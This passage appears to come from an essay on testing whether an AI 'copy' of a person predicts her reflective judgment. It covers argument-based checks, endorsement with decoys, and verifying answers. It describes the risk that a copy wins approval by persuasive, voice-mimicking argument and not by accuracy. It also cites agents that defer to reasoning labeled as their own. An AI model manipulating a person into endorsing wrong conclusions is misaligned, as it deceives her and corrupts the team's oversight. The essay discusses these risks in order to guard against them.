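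Nobody can observe this set directly, since she would have to take every possible perspective. But an analyst can ask her whether one argument trumps another. Suppose a copy predicts that on reflection she would reject a safety plan because the developers tested it only on short tasks. The analyst asks whether this argument supports rejection, and she agrees. She then objects that a long task is just a series of short ones. The copy answers that small errors build up over a series. If she accepts that this defeats her objection, the copy has passed on that point. To pass completely, it must answer every objection she accepts to its supporting arguments and rebut every argument for a claim it says she would not hold.

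Cailloux and Meinard prove that a model that passes has found her deliberated judgment exactly, if four conditions hold:

- She changes her mind about whether one argument trumps another only when some further argument counts against the first.
- If a decisive argument always defeats an objection, she will accept a fuller version of the original argument that includes the answer.
- No argument faces infinitely many objections.
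- No chain of objections goes on forever or runs in a circle.

They call these conditions "quite heroic". Slightly rewording an objection creates a new one, so an argument can easily face endlessly many objections, and vague arguments can lead her in circles. A second theorem requires only a limited set of arguments that meets weaker versions of the conditions and covers the topic, so that she can dismiss any argument outside the set or replace it with one inside. Somebody still has to show that the set covers the topic, and the arguments that would matter most after a century of reflection may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

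The condition about changing her mind also excludes moods, which is difficult for a person whose tired days make up a quarter of her record. Cailloux and Meinard suggest analysts could treat such conditions as rules she agrees to follow. For example, she might promise not to let her mood affect her answers, and the process fails if she later regrets the promise.

The paper is theoretical and reports no trial with real people. Its method seems well suited to checking a copy's reasons, but it could reward persuasiveness, because a skilled arguer may always find a reply that she accepts in the moment. A team could test for this by having the same system argue that she would approve the plan. If it passes just as easily, the team has learned mainly how well the system argues and very little about her.

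### Later endorsement

A much simpler check is to show the person her copy's conclusion and ask whether she agrees. Her agreement is weaker evidence the more often she would also agree with a wrong conclusion. Suppose the team thinks the copy has a 50% chance of having predicted her reflective view correctly, and that she would endorse a correct prediction 90% of the time.

| How often she would endorse a wrong prediction | Chance that the copy is right, given that she endorses it |
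|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

A copy that writes in her voice and knows which arguments she likes could quite often lead her to endorse a conclusion by mistake. The team can estimate how often this happens by mixing in decoys, such as conclusions from copies of her colleagues rewritten in her style. If she endorses most of the decoys, her endorsement of the real prediction is weak evidence for it. The team can also have her write down her own view first, then check whether she moved toward the copy's view.

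Even if a person carefully endorses the copy's conclusion, she does so as she is now, and she might not still agree after another year or after hearing the best argument on the other side. Her refusal is also ambiguous, since the copy may be wrong about her or may have reached a conclusion she isn't ready to accept.

Approval from another language model that imitates her is a poor substitute for her own. Jang and colleagues gave their agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. When they labeled the argument as the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides, depending on the model. A copy that reviews reasoning labeled as its own earlier work may therefore agree because of the label.

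### Verifying the answer instead of the person

Some of a copy's conclusions can be checked without knowing what the mathematician herself would have concluded. Other mathematicians can check a step that the copy calls faulty, and a proof-checking program can verify a new proof that the copy writes in a formal language.

This works even for answers that no version of her has reached. But a verified answer is not evidence that the copy resembles her, so it gives the team no reason to trust the copy's opinion about which research to fund the way it would trust hers.

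A copy that errs 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent checks in a row. A more serious difficulty is that a record of correct answers supports trust in other answers only if the questions are similar. Unlike the 100 test questions, the ones the team most wants help with may have answers it can't check. Whether a safety plan will hold against a system more capable than any that exists is a factual question, but the team may not be able to verify the copy's answer until after acting on it.
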